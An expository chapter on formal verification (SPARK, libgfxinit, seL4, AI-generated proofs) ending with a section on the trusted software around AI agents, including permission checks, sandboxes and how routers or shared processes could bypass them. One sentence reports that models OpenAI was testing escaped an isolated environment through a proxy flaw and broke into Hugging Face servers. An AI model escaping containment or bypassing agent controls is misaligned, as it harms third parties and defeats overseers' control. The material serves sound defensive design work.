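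A proof about a loop has to cover any number of repetitions, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. For a loop that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant is that the current candidate is in the part already searched and that no number in that part is larger. GNATprove proves the invariant by induction, checking that it holds on the first pass and that if it holds on one pass, it holds on the next.

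### The overflow in Tokeneer

Tokeneer is a demonstration system, funded by the US National Security Agency, that controls access using biometrics. Wallenburg shows an error from its original release, in a procedure that reads a duration, multiplies it by 10 and stores the result if it is within an allowed range. With shorter names, the code is:

```
if Raw * 10 <= Last and Raw * 10 >= First then
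   Value := Raw * 10;
```

`Raw` is a signed 32-bit integer. The first line is there to keep bad values away from the second, but it does the multiplication before it compares anything. The SPARK tools derive this condition for it:

```
given:  -2,147,483,648 <= Raw      <= 2,147,483,647
show:   -2,147,483,648 <= Raw * 10 <= 2,147,483,647
```

The condition is false. When `Raw` is 214,748,364, the product is 2,147,483,640, which fits. The next value, 214,748,365, gives 2,147,483,650, which is too large by three. If the compiler has inserted run-time checks, the program raises an error. Without them, the product wraps round on most machines, and some larger inputs can then pass the guard. For example, 429,496,730 times 10 wraps round to 4, which passes if 4 is an allowed duration.

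One repair is to divide the limits instead of multiplying the input:

```
if Raw <= Last / 10 and Raw >= First / 10 then
   Value := Raw * 10;
```

Dividing a limit by 10 cannot overflow. The multiplication in the second line still has its own condition to prove, but the provers can now use the guard to do so, since a `Raw` of at most `Last / 10` gives a product of at most `Last`. Ada's division drops the remainder, so the new guard is exact only if the allowed range includes zero. Otherwise, the guard could accept a value whose product falls just outside one end of the range, and GNATprove would flag the assignment.

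Wallenburg notes that a lot of testing missed the original error. The proof seems to have missed it too. The tools generated 2,623 conditions to prove for Tokeneer's roughly 10,000 lines. Provers settled 2,513 automatically, engineers settled 43 with an interactive prover, and people reviewed and approved the other 67. A sound prover cannot prove a false condition, so if these totals describe the original release, a human reviewer must have approved the false one.

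Another of Wallenburg's examples is a SPARK version of Skein, a candidate for a US standard hash function. The SPARK version closely follows the C reference implementation, and its developers found an arithmetic overflow in the C code while proving their version.

### Five levels of assurance

AdaCore and the French company Thales describe five levels, each of which includes the ones below it. The last column applies them to the payment checker with the daily limit.

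| Level | What it adds | In the payment checker |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK | No functions with hidden side effects |
| Bronze | Flow analysis finds no errors | The program sets the day's total before reading it |
| Silver | Proof that no runtime errors occur | Adding a payment to the total never overflows |
| Gold | Proof of chosen integrity properties | Approved payments never exceed the daily limit |
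| Platinum | Proof of full functional correctness | The checker approves exactly the payments that the rules allow |

Silver requires little specification, because the language already defines what counts as a runtime error. Gold and higher levels require someone to specify what the program should do.

In pilot projects at Thales, which Brosgol and Rogers summarise, engineers brought a 7,000-line command-and-control program to Silver in one day and to Gold in four. They could not bring a small numerical function to Gold, because they found its contracts hard to write and the provers could not prove the property automatically. iFACTS, a 250,000-line system for British air-traffic controllers, is at Silver. Full functional proof takes far more work than Silver or Gold.

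### What libgfxinit and libhwbase do

Before a screen can show anything, software has to find the attached displays, read each one's description of the signals it accepts, and program the graphics hardware to send a suitable signal. libgfxinit does this for the graphics built into Intel processors and chipsets. The code comes from products of the security company secunet, where Nico Huber worked. Huber (2015), in *From wildcat linking to exploring new languages*, offered it to coreboot as a small library. Huber (2016), in *Set up 3rdparty/libhwbase*, describes the companion library, libhwbase, as basic support for input and output, debugging and timers, which libgfxinit needs to build on its own.

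Huber (2016), in *drivers/intel/gma*, connected libgfxinit to coreboot as "another option" for setting up graphics. Each board's developers have to switch it on and list the board's display connectors. A board can instead use Intel's closed graphics code, or leave the display to the payload or the operating system. libgfxinit also needs an Ada compiler and works only on Intel hardware, so making it compulsory would cause trouble for many builders and help few.

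coreboot's documentation page *libgfxinit* lists the 2008 chipsets G45 and GM45, everything from Arrandale (2010) to Coffee Lake (2017), and the low-power Apollo Lake chips as "verified to work". Here "verified" must mean that somebody tried the code on the hardware and saw a picture, because a proof that code has no runtime errors cannot show that a chip works. In the project's code-review system, "Verified" instead means that a developer has checked a patch.

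The developers add support for newer chips slowly. They have since added Tiger Lake (2020). The first patch to support Alder Lake, the generation MSI designed its Z690 board for, entered the repository in May 2023. In April 2024, another patch, for the Alder Lake display clock, was still under review on the coreboot mailing list in its 43rd version.

### Whether anyone still runs the proof

The README for coreboot's *libgfxinit* library says that absence of runtime errors "can be proved automatically" with SPARK GPL 2016, a free release of the tools. This is a claim to the Silver level of the ladder. An edit in May 2022 corrected the README's hyphens but didn't change that sentence. The code has changed a great deal since 2016, so the sentence gives little information about the current version.

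The patches are better evidence, and they show that Huber reran the proof several times. Huber (2018), in *gma pipe setup*, rearranged a calculation because GNATprove "stumbles here when code changes elsewhere". A later patch, Huber's *gma*, probably from 2022 judging by its review number, deals with warnings that had appeared since about the 2019 release of the tools. GNATprove reported that some loop variables might be out of range, although the loops themselves fixed the range. Huber removed the warnings by adding loop invariants that state only "True", which evidently changed how the tool handled the loops.

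A neighbouring patch, Huber's *framebuffer filler*, concerns code that paints the screen. Each pixel's position in memory is its line number times the line length, plus its column, and it must stay inside the picture's memory. GNATprove proved that it does only sporadically until Huber added an upper bound on the start of each line as an intermediate step. The calculation multiplies one variable by another, and Brosgol and Rogers list such non-linear arithmetic among the tools' weak points.

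The proof settings also make results less repeatable. Huber's *Makefile.proof* limits the prover Z3 to 500 steps and one second per attempt, with a comment that the time limit is there because the step limit seems broken. A slower computer may therefore fail to prove a check that a faster one would prove. This cannot make a false condition pass, but it makes an unproved check harder to interpret.

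AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* says that the tool gives false alarms and that developers can justify an unproved check in writing. Huber did this after finding that a Global contract was wrong for the G45 chipset. The corrected contract was too broad for other chips, so the patch, which added 35 lines, also tells GNATprove to accept the difference. Anyone auditing the proof has to read these justifications, because the provers have not checked them.

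Tiger Lake's status is less clear. In a review comment, probably from January 2023, Intel engineer Compostella, in *common*, reported that part of a patch series should have no GNATprove errors except some that needed later patches to fix. Compostella had then stopped to do more urgent work, and the team was already using the whole series internally. The project later accepted Tiger Lake support, but there seems to be no public record of a complete proof run on any recent revision. The maintainers have kept the proof going for years, but a user would have to run it to find out whether it succeeds today.

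A SPARK project can publish a record of its proof results, as the unrelated project adacovex (2026) does. Its proof ledger records that all 876 conditions were proved, with the date and the exact version of GNATprove. Its developers also withdrew an earlier count of 168 unproved conditions that they could not reproduce. When they ran the tool on the same earlier code, 59 checks were unproved at the default effort and 11 at a higher setting.

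### What the proof leaves out

Software controls a graphics chip through registers, which the processor accesses as memory at particular addresses. The library finds some of these addresses only at run time, and using them requires a kind of pointer that SPARK forbids. libhwbase therefore has two versions of the code that reads and writes registers.

The firmware's version of the register-access code, from secunet (2016), turns the address into a pointer and has a setting that makes GNATprove skip it. The version used for the proof, from secunet (2015), replaces the registers with an array. According to the build file in Chromium's copy of libhwbase, the proof leaves out every directory named "ada" and uses files from a directory named "proof" instead. The substitutes listed in coreboot's library cover register access and the code for a PCI device, which is the form in which the graphics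 hardware appears to the processor.

The array models hardware registers fairly carefully. Under its declaration, something outside the program may read or change any element at any time, and reading an element can itself have an effect. A real register may not keep the last value the program wrote, and with this declaration GNATprove's proofs cannot rely on it doing so. GNATprove can still check that each access falls inside the array.

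However, the proof does not establish any connection between the array and the chip. The firmware version has a procedure that points the library at a new address. In the proof version, this procedure only stores the address as a number. If the firmware procedure received a wrong address, the library would write display settings over whatever was there, and every proof would still succeed.

The proof also doesn't cover what the registers mean. Many of them hold several settings in one word. To change one setting, secunet's register code (2016) reads the word, clears some bits, inserts new ones and writes the word back. GNATprove can check the arithmetic, but a person has to check against Intel's manual that the code changes the right bits.

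Developers also have to keep the two versions consistent by hand. The file listing for coreboot's libhwbase (2016) shows no change to the "proof" directory since August 2017, but the directory with the real code changed in June 2021 to use a "volatile" pointer type, which tells the compiler that memory can change without the program writing to it. The proof's array had been volatile since 2015, so the two versions may have differed on this point for years without causing any proof to fail.

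libhwbase's build file also tells the compiler to leave out run-time checks. Brosgol and Rogers count this as a benefit of Silver, since checks for impossible errors waste time. But it raises the cost of a stale proof. If someone adds a faulty line and nobody runs GNATprove again, there is no check in the finished program to catch the fault.

The proof also depends on the C code around the library. In an example from Brosgol and Rogers, a SPARK program calls a C function to read a character. The function's contract specifies a result between 0 and 127, and GNATprove assumes this without checking the C code. If the function returns 200, the proof rests on a false assumption, so testers have to establish that the function meets its contract. When C calls SPARK, as in coreboot, the C code has to meet the SPARK code's preconditions. The C code also shares memory with the library, and nothing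 stops a stray C pointer from overwriting the library's variables. A proved payment checker inside an unproved harness would be exposed in the same way, unless something kept their memory separate.

### Faults in the display code

Most of the faults reported in libgfxinit are of kinds that a proof at Silver does not address. Compostella, in *connector_info*, fixed one in the default colour depth. On some boards the library chose a depth of 6 for the first HDMI port. The HDMI output does not support that depth, and the monitor rejected the signal. Six is within the range of its type, so there was no runtime error to find. A contract requiring that the depth is never 6 on an HDMI port could have ruled out the fault, but somebody would first have had to take that rule from the manual.

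A more serious fault affected Tiger Lake. When the library switched off all displays, it wrote to a register to disable a part of the graphics hardware that could already be off. According to a July 2024 patch in coreboot's *libgfxinit* repository (2016), this could lock up something inside the processor, which hung Linux and stopped the reset button from working. Huber suspected that the part had no power, and changed the code to skip the write. The write was legal SPARK and went to a valid position in the array, but the array model does not account for register accesses that stop the machine.

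Other reports concern display detection. With some video adapters, the screen sometimes stays dark unless libgfxinit reads the display's description twice, so Rowe (2025), of the Libreboot project, added a patch that makes it do so. Purism's *librem 14*, a bug report about a laptop, describes an external monitor that ran at too low a resolution whenever Linux started. The log showed that libgfxinit had not detected the connected monitor. With a build that used Intel's closed graphics code, the resolution seemed to be right.

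coreboot may not notice when display set-up fails. The library returns 1 to the C code for success and 0 for failure, but the documentation says that only finding no display counts as a failure. If a later step goes wrong, such as negotiating the connection to a DisplayPort monitor, the C code still receives a 1. The proof is compatible with a blank screen and a report of success.

### NVIDIA's firmware and its testers

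NVIDIA uses SPARK where a fault would do more damage. *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, AdaCore, 2020) reports that the company had been investigating the language for its most sensitive firmware since 2018. *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (Security Point Break, 2025), which covers an NVIDIA talk, reports that the company had written two critical components in SPARK by 2025. One is the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which nobody can change after manufacture. The other is a separation kernel, a small program that keeps other programs apart.

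These run on processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a summary of a related talk, says that NVIDIA is shipping over a billion RISC-V cores. The figure covers all of the company's RISC-V cores and does not show how many run SPARK code.

At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, Zabrocki and Matrosov, two NVIDIA employees whose job was to attack the company's own products, presented an attack on firmware written in SPARK. They translated the compiled program back into readable code and, while studying it, found a weakness in the RISC-V instruction set itself. They exploited it by glitching the chip, which means briefly disturbing it physically so that it misbehaves. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* treats this as a success for SPARK, and the testers seem to have found no flaw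 in the source code. But the attack still worked, because a proof about source code assumes that the processor behaves as documented.

The next year's talk, *Exploitation in the era of formal verification*, was less flattering. In their abstract, Zabrocki and Tereshkin promise to show real vulnerabilities they had encountered that are "still possible in the formally proven software", along with a working exploit for one of them. Moy summarises the talk for AdaCore in *When Formal Verification with SPARK is the Strongest Link*. The testers had examined 17 projects since 2020, and they compared three in SPARK with six in C or C++. They found fewer security bugs in the SPARK projects and called the difference huge. The remaining bugs were in the software's design and in the interfaces between hardware and software.

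The comparison is small, at three projects against six, and the teams that chose SPARK may already have been more careful. Moy also works for the company that sells the tools. But NVIDIA's own testers had no obvious reason to favour SPARK, and the pattern is plausible. About 70% of the security bugs that Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have reported involve memory safety. SPARK's rules and proofs largely prevent such bugs, so the testers could spend their time on deeper faults. Nobody was attacking libgfxinit, but its known bugs are in the same two places.

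NVIDIA combines proof with protections built into its chips. The 2025 talks describe protections such as memory tagging, which detects many uses of the wrong memory while a program runs, and control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from diverting a program to code of their choice. In AdaCore's own summary of one talk, Bristol says NVIDIA uses SPARK for selected firmware components, as one layer of defence among several.

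## What it costs to prove code correct, and what proofs have missed

Engineers at Thales brought a program to Silver in a day, but proving full functional correctness has usually taken years. The best records of this work come from seL4, the kernel that Alhindi's payment agents run on, because its developers published how long each part of the proof took.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A kernel has full control of the processor, so a bug anywhere in it can damage anything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only the work that needs this control, such as separating programs' memory, passing messages between programs and checking their rights. Even device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

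Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that connects four versions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification defines what each system call does, including when it fails.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code implements them efficiently.
4. The binary is the compiler's translation of the C code.

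For each neighbouring pair, the developers proved that the lower version can do only what the higher one allows. Together these proofs show that the binary does only what the abstract specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, overflows a buffer or runs code injected by an attacker. Because the proofs extend to the binary, the compiler does not have to be trusted.

A kernel could meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification let one program read another's memory. The developers therefore also proved that the specification enforces integrity, meaning that no program can change data without the right to write to it, and confidentiality, meaning that no program can read or infer another's data without permission.

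Proving confidentiality took more work, because a specification that leaves a choice open can permit a leak. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to run either of two waiting programs next. The C code could base the choice on a secret and still satisfy the specification. The developers spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices and repairing the proofs this broke.

The proofs also rest on assumptions. Trustworthy Systems lists the assembly code and 1,200 lines of C, mainly for starting the kernel, as unverified. The developers assume that the hardware works and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) adds that its model of the machine leaves out time, so one program might still learn another's secret by measuring how long something takes. The security proofs apply only if the system's access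 rights meet certain conditions, which the proof tool can check for each system.

The proofs are also specific to a processor, and none of them models the boot process. In 2014 they covered two generations of ARM chips, and the version for Intel's x86 processors was unverified. By 2017 the proof for 64-bit Intel chips was nearly complete.

### Where the 20 person-years went

Klein and colleagues break down the effort as follows. Some of the figures are careful counts, and others are estimates that they call conservative.

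| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof from C to binary | 2 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |

The usually quoted figure of 20 person-years covers the second to fifth rows, which add up to 20.5. That is about nine times the effort of building the kernel. The work produced 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Later additions brought the proofs to more than 600,000 lines by 2017.

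Most of the work in the largest proof went into invariants, statements that must hold before and after every kernel operation. One invariant is that every thread queued to run is able to run. A redesign of the scheduler introduced this invariant, and proving the new code correct took nine person-months.

The proof also revealed 144 defects in the C code, roughly one for every 50 to 60 lines. Student projects and the x86 port had already revealed another 16 before verification started in earnest. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update. For example, ARM's interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code tested for this value, but one place tested for zero. Simple mistakes like these could often crash the kernel or make it insecure.

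Every later change to the kernel requires checking the proof again and often repairing it. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. In a more fundamental change, the developers added a permission that a program can use once, to answer a message, and then loses. This affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to reverify, because it broke invariants about creating and deleting permissions that the rest of the kernel relied on.

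Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 and its proof at $362 per line, less than the industry's rule of thumb of about $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of security certification. But seL4 took 22.7 person-years, compared with an estimated 4 for ordinary development of a similar kernel. They expected that another team could reuse the tools and method to finish a new kernel and its proof in 8 person-years.

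### Scaling to larger systems

The seL4 proof covered roughly 10,000 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, or 500 lines per person-year. At that rate, proving a 500,000-line system correct would take 1,000 person-years. The developers estimated that the proof for a second kernel would take 6 person-years, and at that faster rate the same system would take 300 person-years. At the original rate, proving just the code added to coreboot in release 26.06 would take 280 person-years.

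This arithmetic assumes that effort grows in proportion to size, which is probably too optimistic. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) measured the size of a formal statement by the number of different definitions it depends on. It found that proof size grows with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needs about four times as much proof. The data came from 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results used to build a large proof) in seL4 and a public archive, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

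Klein and colleagues combined this result with two other measurements from seL4. The specification of a system call grows in proportion to its code, and the effort of a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length. Together, the three results suggest that effort grows with the square of the system's size. A system 50 times as large as seL4 would then need 2,500 times the effort, or 50,000 person-years. microkerneldude (2025), in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification*, objects to ranking projects by their ratio of proof to code, because this growth would give a larger project a higher ratio even if its engineers were equally good.

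The figure of 50,000 is unreliable as a forecast because the square law describes single lemmas rather than whole systems, and the three studies measured slightly different things. The law also fits much less well unless the researchers first exclude definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. A later study of the archive found the pattern in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software proofs were prominent among the best fits.

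If the square law holds for systems, it is a strong reason to divide them. Suppose proving a system of size *n* takes *cn²* person-years, for some constant *c*. Splitting it into *k* equal parts that engineers can verify separately reduces the work to *k* × *c*(*n*/*k*)², or *cn²*/*k*. For the 500,000-line system, 50 separate parts would bring the total back to 1,000 person-years. But this works only if no part can interfere with another except through a small interface, and engineers have to prove that too. The one-use permission in seL4 took so much work because a kernel's parts depend heavily on each other.

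### Proofs written by AI

These costs come from a time when people wrote the proofs. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), someone writes the steps of a proof, and a small program called the proof checker accepts or rejects them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. The model therefore stays out of the trusted base, as the invoice reader did when a checker examined its payments.

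Results improved quickly from late 2025. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (November 2025) reported an agent that proved 30.9% of a set of lemmas from programs in a verification competition. The agent also proved 12 lemmas about Linux memory management code, while earlier methods had proved between 2 and 10. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026) described how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, developed a correctness proof for one step of a compiler. The researchers guided it and reviewed the proofs but wrote none of them.

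seL4 was harder. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), from March, shows one of its theorems that language models could not prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant. The researchers responded with a specially trained model and hand-written rules for repairing its output. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found such special machinery unnecessary. Its authors gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, running the general-purpose model Opus 4.7, and got better results than the specialised systems had.

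In October 2026 Anthropic and a company named Theorem applied the approach to software already in wide use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. For each library, people had already written small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions.

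According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of those test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). Rocq's checker verified the proofs. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and they assume a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They do not cover functions that the tests never reach.

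OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a test program of 18,000 machine instructions. That program's proof was about as long as all the proofs the seL4 project had accumulated by 2017.

Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, and its post lists 15 people. If they had all worked full time for a month, the total would be 15 person-months, not counting any earlier work on the tools. Because tests already existed, the team did not have to write the 239 specifications from scratch. People still had to decide what to prove and which models of the processor and of Linux to trust. Some programs passed only after Claude fixed bugs in them, and the team published specifications for other programs that it could not prove correct.

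The comparison with seL4 is unfair because freedom from crashes, which is close to the Silver level in SPARK, is a weaker property than the full functional correctness that seL4's developers proved. OpenNET reports one stronger result, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

Other teams are working on the processors and kernels that most computers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program, including its standard C library, running on Linux. The team combined AI models with expert guidance. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but most coreboot machines use it.

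Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, has a less complete proof for the Linux kernel code behind the flaw CVE-2024-53104. The code reads its input twice, first to count items and then to store them, and the flaw occurs if it stores more items than it counted. The company has proved that its version of the code never counts too few items, but the full theorem still depends on four unproved lemmas.

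Engineers who used to write proofs by hand expect agents to save them a lot of work. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that a blockchain never accepts a transaction whose sender cannot pay the fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the paper says it would not be surprising if agents could now do more than 95% of that work.

### Flaws that proofs missed

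In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most came from false assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

A case from 2026 follows the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes removing the proofs and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on code it knew was verified, and telling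 it to attack what was left. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, almost 106 million runs, and found two bugs, neither in the verified code.

The first bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes and crash the program.

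The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads file data into them as if there were room for all *n*. This is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in the payment checker's daily limit, but it was in code that the proof assumes to be correct. It affected every version of Lean up to then.

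Neither case shows a theorem that was false. They do show the places where a verified system can fail.

The specification can be wrong or too weak. lean-zip's theorem that decompression reverses compression would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged, and it doesn't cover files made by other compressors, so the developers also needed proofs about the compression format. In seL4, the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification alone. Comparing two descriptions of the kernel exposed those problems, but it would have missed a mistake that appeared in both.

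The interface to unverified code can fail, as with the archive reader and most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. kirancodes recalls a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified part that reads the source code and none in the verified optimisation steps.

The tools or the runtime can also be faulty. A bug in the proof checker could cause it to accept a false theorem, while the bug in Lean's runtime made the running program unsafe even though the theorem was true. Such faults are rarer, but they affect every program built on the same tools.

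The verified parts have held up well. Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter on a system built around seL4, in a US defence research programme that also hired attackers. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers started with full control of a Linux system on the mission computer and could not break out of it to disturb the rest. The same team had broken into the earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. This result suggests that the assumptions were reasonable, though the developers do not call it a proof of security, since the attackers might have missed something.

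### Whether small code still matters

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small so that people could inspect them line by line. AI has weakened this argument, because models can inspect more than a few thousand lines without fatigue. It has also shown how much earlier inspection missed. The OSS-Fuzz libraries are open source and had been through extensive automated testing, but according to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in them that fuzzing had not caught, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Attackers can use the same models, so a clean audit by people is weaker evidence of security than it was a few years ago, even for small programs.

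Formal languages have also been used to find bugs in the software around AI agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code. Cherny had a model describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in formal languages such as Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them this way does not show that the remaining code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with those choices, but the flaws in lean-zip support their view.

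A person still has to read the specification, and its length depends on the property being proved. "This program never crashes" is the same statement for a thousand lines of code as for a million, so if a model can write the proof, the size of the code hardly matters to the reader. In seL4, however, the full description of what the program should do grew in proportion to the code. Klein and colleagues recommend proving short, general properties of such a specification, as they did with integrity and confidentiality, so that people do not have to judge it line by line.

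Having a model write the specification too doesn't remove this work. A model that has trouble proving a property could propose a weaker one, and the checker would accept a valid proof of it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about AI and proof but isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean very different things.

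Code size also matters for everything outside the proof. A verified checker that runs on Linux with a large runtime depends on both, and easier proofs help only if somebody extends them to those layers. Until then, an engineer can shrink the unverified part by leaving out unneeded features. If lean-zip's users had needed only to compress single streams of data, they could have left out the archive reader, which contained the bug.

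The payment checker's approved-list rule, that no money goes to an account that is not on the list, is short enough for anyone at the firm to read. A rule that the firm must owe each payment would be much harder to specify. It would require a formal description of invoices, deliveries and disputes, and someone who knows the business would have to check that description however easy the proof was.

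## The fixed software around an AI agent, and how large it is

Enforcing the approved-list rule takes far more code than stating it, because a model's request crosses many programs on its way to the bank.

### The path of one payment

Suppose the firm's agent has two tools. One pays invoices, and the other runs short programs that the model writes, for example to add up a long list of charges. The model reads an invoice and returns a tool call to pay a supplier $1,200.

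The call may pass through a router before it reaches the firm. A router is a service between agents and model providers that manages accounts and billing for several providers. It decrypts everything that passes through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the router's operator can therefore replace one valid tool call with another, and the agent cannot notice because it never receives the original.

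The harness passes the call to a parser, which extracts the action, the account and the amount. The permission check compares these with the firm's rules. If it allows the payment, a tool adapter writes the request in the bank's format and a credential store adds the password. The request goes through a network proxy that allows connections only to permitted addresses. A log records the call and the decision, and the harness adds the bank's reply to the next prompt.

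If the model outputs a request to run a program, the harness starts the program in a sandbox, which restricts the files and connections it can use. An operator can halt the agent with a stop switch. All of this software runs on an operating system, on a machine that firmware started.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that attaches credentials to a call only after approving it. An agent that held a bank password could contact the bank directly, so the design also requires every outbound connection to go through the gateway.

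The table assumes that the firm runs the check, the adapter and the credential store in a separate process from the harness.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Could its failure alone let the agent pay an unapproved account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's text | A tool call, and later the next prompt | No |
| Parser | The tool call as text | Action, account and amount | Yes, if the check and the adapter receive different accounts |
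| Permission check | The parsed call and the rules | Allow or refuse | Yes |
| Tool adapter | An approved call | A request in the bank's format | Yes, by writing in another account |
| Credential store | The bank request | The same request with the password | Yes, by giving the agent the password |
| Sandbox | A program the model wrote | The program's output | Yes, if the program can then reach the check or the password |
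| Network proxy | Outgoing connections | Connections to permitted addresses | No, because the agent still lacks the password |
| Log | Calls and decisions | A record | No, but nobody may find out what happened |
| Stop switch | An operator's command | A halted agent | No, but the agent keeps running |
| Operating system | Requests from every program | Memory, files and connections | Yes |
| Firmware | A machine that is switched off | A running operating system | Yes |

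For other limits, the proxy can be the most important part. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July, models it was testing escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The proxy was ordinary, non-learned software.

### A test for the trusted base

The last column of the table is based on a test that applies to any part of a system. A part belongs to the trusted base if an attacker could let the agent exceed its limits by replacing that part with their own version, even when everything else works.

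The trusted base depends on which limits the firm sets. If the firm adds a daily maximum and the check reads the day's total from the log, a false log lets the agent overspend, so the log becomes part of the trusted base. So does the proxy if invoices must never leave the firm, and the stop switch if an operator must be able to halt the agent within a minute.

Some published lists include parts that are easy to forget. *Agent libOS*, a 2026 paper on a system for running agents, counts the Python interpreter, the storage software, the host's operating system and the human operator who approves a request. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, includes the code that displays information to the user and the channel that separates what the user typed from what they pasted. Both make sense under the test, since a person who sees the wrong account number on the screen will approve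 the wrong payment.

The test can also put learned components back into the trusted base. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places all models and classifiers outside it, on the grounds that their output cannot have any effect without passing through ordinary code. But the paper also allows some rules to depend on a classifier, for instance to decide whether a document is sensitive. If the classifier marks a secret file as public, ordinary code that correctly releases public files will release the secret file too. The classifier is therefore part of the trusted base for that rule.

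Whether the harness is in the trusted base depends on where the permission check runs. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several platforms for running agents. In AIOS, agents can run in the same server process as the code that controls them, so they share its memory and can bypass its interface. SmythOS keeps its access rules in the application's own process, where any code that reaches the underlying object can bypass them. Zou and colleagues were arguing for their own system, but their objection to these designs follows from Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper proof. If the check shares a process with the harness and its plugins, all of that code has to be correct. They concede that their own design would also fail if an agent kept its own credentials or had another route to its tools.

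### How large harnesses are

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses, about four million lines in all. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines, and its built-in safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. The largest, OpenAI's Codex, has about 1.1 million lines. Claude Code has around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to a *Fortune* report on Anthropic's accidental leak of the source code (Nolan, 2026).

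Completing tasks does not seem to need this much code. In spring 2026, mini-SWE-agent's developers reported a score of over 74% on a standard programming benchmark. OpenHands has between 80,000 and 110,000 lines of code, and its developers reported 77.6%. The two teams used different models, so the comparison is rough.

Much of the extra code has nothing to do with enforcement either. About three-fifths of OpenCode, not counting tests, is client code, including its terminal, web and desktop interfaces. Codex has hundreds of thousands of lines for things like server connections, plugins and a voice feature. An engineer who keeps the harness out of the trusted base can ignore all of this code.

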